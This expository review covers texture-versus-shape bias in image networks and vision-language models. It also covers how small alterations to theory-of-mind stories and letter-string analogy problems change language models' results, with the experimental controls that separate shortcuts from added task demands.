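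The table gives the decisions on 100 conflict pictures, the shape bias that follows from them, and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Pictures used besides photographs | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
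| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings more than quadrupled the number of shape decisions but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy with only 22 shape decisions. The network trained on stylised photographs ranks first by shape bias but only fourth by the number of shape decisions. Across the six networks, the rank correlation with corruption accuracy is about +0.26 for shape bias and −0.14 for shape decisions. Six networks are too few to infer much from either correlation, but someone using only one score could have concluded that relying on shape goes with higher accuracy or with lower accuracy, depending on the score.

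Mummadi and colleagues concluded that robustness comes from the variety of styles in the training pictures, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. The pictures also need to stay fairly close to natural photographs, which would explain why edge drawings failed and blending worked. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. The main pattern held for three other architectures, including ResNet-50, and for a set of 200 categories.

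Another of their experiments suggests why the two properties can change separately. They froze the filters of the network trained only on photographs and adjusted only the settings that rescale signals between layers. Training these settings on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43% to 77%. When they trained the settings on stylised pictures instead, the number of shape decisions roughly doubled. The ordinary network had therefore already learned features useful for both purposes, but they had little influence on its decisions.

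### A correlation that changes sign

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no clear exceptions. On corrupted pictures and other difficult tests, adversarially trained networks did best at intermediate levels of shape bias. For the remaining networks, shape bias was only moderately related to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and similar renditions, and had no significant relation to the other measures.

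Shape bias may help with sketches because a sketch lacks the textures of a photograph. But Gavrikov and Keuper found no single bias that predicted performance across all their tests. When they compared only networks with the same architecture, many of the correlations in earlier studies disappeared, which suggests that architecture influenced both shape bias and performance.

Kim and colleagues show that the choice of networks can reverse the relationship between accuracy and shape preference. On the old conflict pictures, the more accurate networks had a stronger texture preference when the networks compared had the same architecture but different training, and a stronger shape preference when they had different architectures but similar training.

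Individual networks show both patterns. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images instead of photographs raises its shape bias but lowers its ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-152, which is much deeper than ResNet-18, has both a higher shape bias (29% versus 24%) and higher accuracy (78% versus 70%). Shape bias rises for different reasons in the two cases, and those reasons need not affect accuracy in the same way. A high shape bias could therefore be encouraging when choosing among existing architectures, even though changing the training to increase it might make a network less accurate.

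On their new pictures, Kim and colleagues found that shape preference correlated positively with accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with both sensitivities. This second result is less surprising than the earlier ones, because a network that recognises more outlines and more surfaces is probably better at recognising things in general. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about which cue matters more.

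The animal score of Doshi and colleagues predicted results on all four of their other tests better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with a measure of how much a network relies on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. However, the 86 models differed in architecture, training method and amount of data, so these correlations are open to the same objection as the older ones. Testing whether greater sensitivity to arrangement makes a network more robust would require an experiment like that of Mummadi and colleagues, using a training method that raises the animal score without changing the architecture or clean accuracy. The three methods known for raising shape bias would be poor candidates because they barely change the animal score.

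## What architecture, training and prompts each contribute to shape bias

In the original results on the conflict pictures, AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9% and ResNet-50 one of 22.1%. Most of this gap comes from training rather than architecture. Geirhos's group used an AlexNet trained with the software package Caffe. Hermann and colleagues point out that a PyTorch version with the same architecture, trained on the same photo collection, scored only 25.3%. The PyTorch version learned from randomly cropped photographs, and cropping affects shape bias more than some changes of architecture do.

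To find out what a model contributes to its score, researchers have to keep the pictures and the formula the same and change one thing about the model at a time. Most have used the 2019 conflict pictures, so their percentages are roughly comparable.

### Letters made of letters

Hermann and colleagues first asked whether shape is hard for CNNs to learn. They used Navon figures, in which a large letter is built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Since both come from the same alphabet, neither is harder to name in principle. There is no such guarantee for images that combine a cat's shape with the texture of elephant skin.

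Hermann and colleagues made 3,250 images of large letters built from small ones, tilted by up to 45 degrees, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. They tested the networks that named the large letter on images built from small letters that had not appeared in training. Both architectures learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned them from fewer images and in less training time. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches did worse on the large letters, which suggests that the task requires combining distant parts of the image. Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet more than from any built-in tendency of CNNs.

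But each network had labels for only one of the two letters, so it had no choice of cue. When both cues predict the label, as in Kayyam's experiment with squares and circles, networks tend to learn the one that isn't shape. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* describes similar experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, who made artificial objects that could be sorted by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one patch. People almost always learned the shape, while the networks learned the other feature and used it whenever the two conflicted. The Navon figures show that CNNs can learn shape, but not which cue they will learn first.

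### Crops, blur and noise

In the standard training recipe, the software picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small region of a cat photograph may show only fur but is still labelled "cat". Hermann and colleagues suspected that this teaches networks to rely on texture, so they trained four architectures on crops from the centre of the photograph instead. Shape bias rose in all four, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50. ImageNet accuracy also fell in all four, from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50.

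They then went back to random crops and added other changes to ResNet-50's training one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours in half the pictures | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur in half the pictures | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
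| Noise in half the pictures | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions in three quarters of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled while texture answers halved, so the rise in shape bias is not just an effect of the ratio. Distorted colours, blur and noise together raised shape bias by almost 17 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The remaining changes raised shape bias by another 26 points and lowered accuracy by about five.

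Training can also raise shape bias without reducing accuracy. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures that were at first as blurred, pale and low in contrast as a newborn's vision and gradually improved to match a 25-year-old's. With ordinary training on 1.5 million images, the network had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of photographs correctly. A mild version of the new training raised these figures to 0.70 and 65.0%, and a stronger version raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range. An intermediate version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including two vision transformers.

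Most of the effect came from the contrast changes, which gave a shape bias of 0.73 when used alone, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. To make these changes, the software treats a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes the weak ones. The remaining waves mostly carry the overall structure of the objects. The scores are medians over categories, and most come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) targeted shape more directly by pretraining a network on silhouettes. The resulting model was the only one in the paper's comparison with a shape bias above one half.

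The effect of altering the training pictures can also be mistaken for an effect of the training goal. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% when trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, and 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. But SimCLR also crops, blurs and distorts the colours of its training pictures, and a network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way scored 40.4%. The goal can still matter, since a ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, while one trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture, using a method other than SimCLR, scored 14.4%.

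### Shape information that the output ignores

A network with a low shape bias may fail to detect outlines, or it may detect them but barely use them in its classifications. Hermann and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using networks trained on ImageNet, with their weights fixed. They ran the conflict pictures through a network, recorded the activity of one layer, and trained one linear decoder to identify each picture's shape from that activity and another to identify its texture. A linear decoder computes weighted sums of the layer's activity values.

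The decoders applied to ResNet-50's last layer before its final averaging step correctly identified the shape in 66.2% of new pictures and the texture in 80.9% (chance was 6.25%). The network's own labels matched the shape in only 16.3% of pictures. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to decode than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), but the network's own labels matched the shape in only 19.3% of pictures.

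A layer with only two numbers shows how this can happen. Let s be +1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and let t be +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. Suppose the network computes

total = s + 3t

and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. A cat with elephant skin gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer is "elephant". A decoder that gives s a weight of 1 and t a weight of 0 names the right shape every time. In this network, shape is perfectly decodable and the shape bias is 0%.

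Decoding therefore shows what information a layer holds, but not whether the network uses it. It can also make the network seem more sensitive to shape than it is, because the decoder learns from shape labels for the conflict pictures, which the network never had. A high score also doesn't mean that the layer represents global shape. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* tested sensitivity to global shape with silhouettes whose local or global shape had been damaged. Plain CNNs showed none. Networks with connections that skip layers or loop back showed weak sensitivity in their middle layers, but lost it closer to the output.

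Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in the final layers of both networks they studied. This suggests that some of the texture bias arises late, where the network turns its features into labels. The finding also fits an experiment in which Mummadi and colleagues roughly doubled a trained network's shape decisions by adjusting only its rescaling settings.

### The case for architecture

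Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made the broadest early comparison of architectures and training methods in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on the conflict pictures and 16 other sets of altered images. Twenty-four of the models were standard CNNs. The others included five vision transformers, five adversarially trained ResNet-50s, networks trained without labels, and networks trained on as many as 940 million images. None matched people's shape bias. The vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most of the standard CNNs, which suggests that architecture affects shape bias. The adversarially trained networks all had the same architecture, and their shape bias rose with the strength of the adversarial training.

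The transformers and the standard CNNs came from different public collections of pretrained models, and two of the transformers were trained on 14 million images instead of about one million. The transformers' higher scores may therefore be partly due to training. Hermann and colleagues had made a better-controlled comparison by replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that passes information between a transformer's patches. Shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. But this attention covered only a small neighbourhood around each position, so the result is weak evidence about vision transformers, whose attention covers the whole image.

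The 2021 study also compared which pictures the models got wrong. Its measure corrects for chance, as kappa does for human raters, so 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same pictures. On the conflict pictures, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored 0.59 after training on the same photographs. Two ResNet-50s scored only 0.27 when one had trained on photographs and the other on stylised images. Changing the training images therefore altered the pattern of errors more than switching between these two architectures. On silhouettes the difference almost disappeared (0.71 against 0.67).

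CLIP offers a further comparison, because its developers trained both CNNs and vision transformers on images with captions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports these shape biases:

| Architecture | Trained with ImageNet labels | Trained with captions (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 20.8% |
| Vision transformer | 45.4% | 60.2% |

Changing from a CNN to a transformer adds 23 points in the first column and 39 in the second. Changing from labels to captions adds 15 points for the transformer and subtracts 1.5 for the CNN. The effect of each factor depends on the other, so no single figure can show how much of the bias is due to architecture. Other differences between the models also confound the comparison. The CLIP transformer is larger than the transformer trained with labels, which learned from an extended version of ImageNet. CLIP also uses a different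 readout, labelling a picture by comparing its embedding with those of written category names.

The ResNet-50 row also shows that captions do not raise shape bias in every network. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that language guidance during training did shift image networks markedly towards shape. It used different conflict pictures, made from a smaller version of ImageNet, so the disagreement could equally come from the pictures or the training.

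Training can change a transformer's shape bias, just as it can change a CNN's texture bias. One CLIP transformer scored 59.8% as released, and a version with further training on ImageNet labels scored 32.1%. Some of that drop may come from the change of readout, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture alone determines shape bias. Training changes alone have moved ResNet-50 from about 20% to about 90%, a larger difference than the one between the two architectures in either column of the table. The evidence does support the weaker claim that architecture influences which cue a network learns from a given set of pictures. That would explain why Malhotra's networks ignored shape in a task where people used it, without implying that other pictures would lead to the same result.

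### Asking a model what it sees

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of embeddings, and a language model takes these along with a text prompt and writes an answer. The experimenter therefore has to choose how to word the question, a choice that doesn't arise when testing ordinary classifiers.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the conflict pictures to models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. In one task, the models chose which of 16 categories listed in the prompt best described the image. In the other, they wrote a short description, and a separate text model matched it to the nearest category. The models that could do both tasks had an average shape bias of 61.6% when choosing from the list and 63.9% when describing the image.

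These averages are far above ResNet-50's 22%, but the language model isn't necessarily the reason. Many of the models use a CLIP transformer as their encoder, and such encoders score about 60% without a language model. When the researchers compared 11 of the models with those models' encoders alone, the differences in shape bias ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points and averaged almost exactly zero, so adding a language model didn't raise shape bias overall.

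Individual models also changed more between the two tasks than the similar averages suggest. Shape bias rose from 56.0% with the list to 66.2% with descriptions in one version of LLaVA-NeXT, but fell from 73.8% to 67.7% in a version of InstructBLIP. This is partly because the text model assigns a description to one of the 16 categories even when it names none of them. GPT-4V named no category in 60% of its descriptions, and excluding these raises its shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%.

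Studies of newer models often measure the ability to recognise shapes and textures rather than a preference for one over the other. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests how well models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can match shapes and textures across different pictures. In one of its tasks, GPT-4o scored between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the conditions, and people scored 0.97 or 0.98.

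Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the outline of an object. It named the object in 15.2% of them, compared with 36.2% for their best ResNet-50. According to the paper's results section, the vision-language models were explicitly instructed to look for the shape. But the prompt in the methods section describes the model as an ImageNet classifier and requires it to choose one of 1,000 labels. A model that names the scene is following that prompt, so the low score may reflect the prompt more than the model's vision.

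### How far a prompt can move the score

Neutral changes to the prompt's wording made very little difference to shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues gave a small LLaVA-NeXT model five versions of the multiple-choice question, including one with no instruction, and the model's shape bias stayed between 59.2% and 60.2%.

Prompts that name a cue had more effect. The researchers asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the picture. They also had a second language model search for better prompts by proposing one, receiving the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and trying again. These prompts moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the test pictures, so the prompts that shifted shape bias most might work less well on new ones.

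Prompts could lower the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 much further than they could raise it. The model scored 68.3% with the neutral prompt and had the widest reported range across prompts (23.3 points). Altering the images had a far larger effect. Adding noise, which obscures texture, raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7%, and shuffling small squares of the image lowered it to 6.1%.

The researchers compare this limited control with the 2019 human experiment, in which an instruction to ignore shape lowered people's shape bias from 96% to about 70%. The ratios are similar, but the instruction made people worse at the task as a whole, whereas the models still named one of the two cues about as often as before. Hermann and colleagues calculated that people given this instruction named the right texture in only 14.2% of pictures. Combined with a shape bias of about 70%, this implies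 that they named the shape in about a third of pictures and neither cue in about half. The brief display of each picture may have made an unfamiliar instruction harder to follow.

Instructions also change what the score measures. If a model is asked to identify the texture and answers "elephant", it has followed the instruction, so the answer doesn't show which cue it would have used otherwise. Only the neutral prompt measures something like a preference, while prompts that name a cue measure how well a user can control the model. A single percentage can't convey both, so it makes more sense to report that InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose shape in 68% of counted decisions with a neutral prompt, and that other prompts could lower this to about 49%.

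Test-time settings can affect shape bias even in a network that takes no prompt. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studied networks trained both to classify pictures and to model what pictures look like. Before classifying a picture, such a network can adjust it over several steps to make it more probable under the network's own model. Depending on the balance between the two training goals, a few of these steps either pushed the picture towards texture or strengthened the shape bias. The steps don't change the weights, so a report of such a network's shape bias is incomplete without the number of steps.

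The prompt is usually the missing detail when a vision-language model is used in practice. A textile company might tell a model to inspect the weave of a fabric and report what the item is. The model's shape bias under the question "Which option best describes the image?" would not reliably predict its answers to that prompt, so the company would need to test the model with its own instructions.

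## Reasoning tests on language models whose verdict changes with small alterations

Neutral changes of wording hardly moved the shape bias of a vision-language model, but in tests of reasoning, changing a few words has often turned a language model's pass into a failure. The usual method is to take an item that a model answers correctly, alter one detail and compare the two answers. The longest arguments over such tests have been about two tasks from psychology, one on what the characters in a story believe and the other on patterns in strings of letters.

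### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. Psychologists often test it in young children with a story in which a character has a false belief. In the best-known version, the unexpected transfer task, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child has to keep Sally's belief apart from their own. A child who answers "in the box" has gone by where the marble is. In the unexpected contents task, a container holds something other than what it appears to, such as sweets in a crayon box, and the child has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

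In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories like these to language models. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but has a label that says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside, reads the label. Kosinski measured the probability the model assigned to each word as the continuation of an unfinished sentence. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, it gave "popcorn" 100%. The model's answers separated Sam's belief from what the bag contained, and Kosinski judged its results comparable to those of nine-year-olds.

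The version of Kosinski's theory-of-mind study published in 2024 covered 11 models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories for it, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone designing it, or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

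### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rejected the dilemma because he did not think the models had really passed. He altered Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief.

In one alteration, the bag is made of transparent plastic. It still contains popcorn and no chocolate, and is still labelled "chocolate". Sam looks at the bag to read the label, so she sees the popcorn and should believe that the bag contains popcorn, despite the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of", and gave "popcorn" 0%.

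The result depended on the question, however. When the story continued by saying that Sam was delighted with her find and "loves eating", the model put "popcorn" ahead, by 58% to 36%. This answer also depended on the spacing of the prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported a failure on the second question too, which he later traced to a double space in his prompt. With the extra space, the model put "chocolate" ahead at 53%.

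He did the same with a transfer story. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. For the original story, GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to the correct answer, that John thinks the cat is in the basket. The table shows its answers about the character's belief in all eight altered stories.

| Alteration | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
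| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate, or no way to tell | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | Second container | First container (94%) |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | Second container | First container (97%) |
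| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Second container | First container (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Second container | First container (99%) |

Ullman argued that failures on slightly altered problems should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, crediting it with 99% success at multiplication would be wrong, because it has probably memorised the small ones.

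All eight errors repeat the answer to the original story, as we would expect if the model had learned a pattern from many stories like Sally's. But some of the altered stories also contain hints that favour the wrong answer. The version with transparent containers still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The version about Mark says the same of both men, although Mark moved the cat himself. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations of this kind to 757 people as well as to the GPT models. The models did poorly, as in Ullman's study, but people also failed half of the alterations. A model's failure on one of these stories is therefore weak evidence that it lacks something people have, unless people pass the same story.

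### Which step the model misses

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which step goes wrong. They used 14 stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They made small additions to the stories, each stating one thing a reader would normally infer, and ran every version 20 times. Guessing between the two foods would be right 50% of the time.

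| Version of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Transparent container | 20% |
| "See-through" in place of "transparent" | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Adds that Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Adds that she looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| Adds that she looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Adds that she looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

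The last two rows are controls that add a sentence about as long as the successful one. The last also refers to Anna's state of mind. Neither raised the score nearly as much, so GPT-4's improvement depended on the specific information that Anna had recognised the ice cream. That information would not have helped a model that always answered with the label. GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching 54%.

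However, the successful sentence also reveals part of the answer. Whether GPT-4's errors count as failures of theory of mind depends on what the term covers. They do if it includes working out what someone knows from what they can see. If it covers only reasoning from a known belief to its consequences, GPT-4 could mostly do that and lacked a common-sense principle about looking. Ullman chose his alterations because he considered such principles part of theory of mind and thought children could grasp them. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models go beyond pattern matching but still fall short of robust, human-like theory of mind.

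Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to another ambiguity. Researchers who report success usually ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while those who report failure ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. A few studies have examined the computation more directly. In one, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues trained linear decoders on the internal activity of two small models processing false-belief stories. The decoders could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. As with shape in image networks, this shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it to answer.

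### Newer models on the altered stories

The scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now out of date. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have been trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on seven of his eight alterations. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box himself and then labels it "nike shoes". They gave the stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

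Each story had two questions, for a total of 14 points. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two scored 9 each. The scoring was lenient because models received half a point for correcting a wrong answer when asked to explain it. Even so, this is a large improvement on GPT-3.5, whose stated beliefs were wrong in all of Ullman's alterations.

Most of the remaining errors came from two stories, one with transparent containers and one with an object on a container instead of in it. GPT-5 got half marks on the first, and all other scores on the two stories were zero. In the second story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while Adu is at school, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude labelled this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. de Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories are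 hard because the reader has to picture the scene. Claude's remark is at least as consistent with the model following a memorised pattern. Adding a sentence in which Adu sees the flower as he walks in, as Pi's group did with the ice cream, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The comparison within Claude is the best evidence that reasoning helps, because the other models differ in more than reasoning. But reasoning doesn't protect against every alteration. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that added typing errors to standard benchmark questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points with reasoning off and by about 15 with it on. A typing error doesn't change the right answer, whereas making the container transparent reverses it, so a model may cope with one alteration and not the other.

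*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, concludes that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still tend to fail when the format changes slightly. It adds that models that correctly state what someone else believes do not always act accordingly.

### A question that a model would not answer

Strachan and colleagues showed that altering only the question can matter as much as altering the facts, as researchers did in the false-belief stories. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA2-70B on several theory-of-mind tests, with 15 separate sessions for each test. The study also included 1,907 people.

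One test used stories about faux pas, remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but tended to reply that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. This counted as an error, and GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, although it matched or beat them on all the others. GPT-3.5 failed almost every item. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, got everything right in all but one session and outscored people.

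The researchers considered three explanations for GPT-4's errors. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might produce several possibilities without being able to rank them, or it might rank one highest but avoid committing to it. To distinguish between these, they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly. It had seemed not to understand the story when asked the first question, but its answers to the second showed that it had drawn the expected inference and avoided stating it. The researchers suggest that this caution comes from training meant to stop the model from making things up. GPT-4's first answer was arguably the more accurate one, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

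But the new question shared a weakness with the original. The speaker never knew the crucial fact, so a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would get full marks without using the story. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, suggested that the speaker did know in another, and was neutral in the third. They tested the models and 900 people on these stories. GPT-4's answers changed with the story in the same direction as people's, and 42 of its 90 responses to the neutral versions were undecided. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the story was neutral or implied that the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its near-perfect score on the original test had probably come from a bias that happened to match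 the answer key.

### Letters in an unfamiliar order

Researchers had the same argument about analogies. In a letter-string problem, the solver sees one string change into another and has to change a third in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

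Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on the many alphabetical sequences in its training text. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave it a shuffled alphabet, in which the fourth to ninth letters are k w b f z t and the 13th to 18th are q a h v g m.

Suppose that q a h v becomes q a h m in this alphabet, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The first three letters stay the same, and the last moves forward two places, from v, the 16th letter, to m, the 18th. The last letter of k w b f is f, the 7th, so it becomes t, the 9th, and the answer is k w b t. The ordinary alphabet doesn't help, because m comes before v in it.

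Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols. They gave the problems to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy remained high with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was smaller on more complex problems, such as those with reversed strings or extra letters mixed in, because people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making.

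### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet had made the task harder for reasons unrelated to analogy. The solver has to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. A model might correctly infer that the last letter moves on by two places and still name the wrong letter.

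To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used these programs to look up the positions of letters. It solved 40 of 60 problems in which letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 in which they moved by two. Its accuracy was not significantly different from people's, whereas ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse. The results were almost the same with a second shuffled alphabet they had made up for the purpose, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the published problems. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different but valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string.

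The errors also support the explanation about counting. On one type of problem, the model had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on, and it got nine out of ten wrong. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one instead of running a program to measure the gap in the example. In the tenth, it ran such a program and got the answer right.

But the version of GPT-4 that could run programs also usually wrote out its reasoning at length, while the prompt for ordinary GPT-4 asked for the answer alone. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Testing a version that reasoned without running programs, or a prompt that listed each letter's position, would have shown how much of the improvement was due to counting.

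Lewis and Mitchell had tested whether the models could follow the order of the new alphabet by asking for the letter just before or after a given one. The models were generally accurate, which is evidence that they could. But a complete problem needs several such steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a problem requires five, it will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if it understands the analogy perfectly.

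The results on number grids are harder to explain by counting. The solver fills in a missing entry, which is normally at the bottom right. Moving the gap left people's accuracy unchanged but sharply reduced the models'. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the obstacle. Moving the gap doesn't change the rule that generates the grid, but it may still make the task harder, because the model has to work out which row and column the gap is in.

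Later results are similarly divided. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched human accuracy on a newer task that encodes the meanings of words in strings of symbols, while GPT-4 and the largest Llama model fell short. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and scored each letter separately. One task was to replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, so that b c d became a c d. After two worked examples, a Gemma model got the first letter right in 23.6% of problems and the unchanged third letter right in 100%, so most of its errors were in the letter it had to compute. The third letter only had to be copied, however, so the perfect score there doesn't prove that the model understood the rule.

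### Telling a shortcut from an added demand

In both disputes, a model passed the original item and failed the altered one, and two explanations predicted that result. The model may have passed by using a shortcut that the alteration disabled, such as a remembered story pattern. Or the alteration may have added a task demand, such as counting positions, that the model couldn't meet. Failing an item doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the competence being tested, so the altered item alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but three controls can.

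| Control | Result that favours a shortcut | Result that favours an added demand |
|---|---|---|
| Test the extra skill on its own | The model has the skill but still fails the altered item | The model lacks the skill |
| Supply the missing step | The model still fails | The model passes |
| Give the altered item to people | People pass easily | People fail too |

None of these is conclusive alone. A model can perform a step correctly in isolation but fail at it in a longer problem. Supplying a step makes the prompt longer and can give away the answer, so it needs a matched control like the sentence about recognising the label. People may pass because they meet the extra demand without effort, as most adults do when they find the next letter in a printed list.

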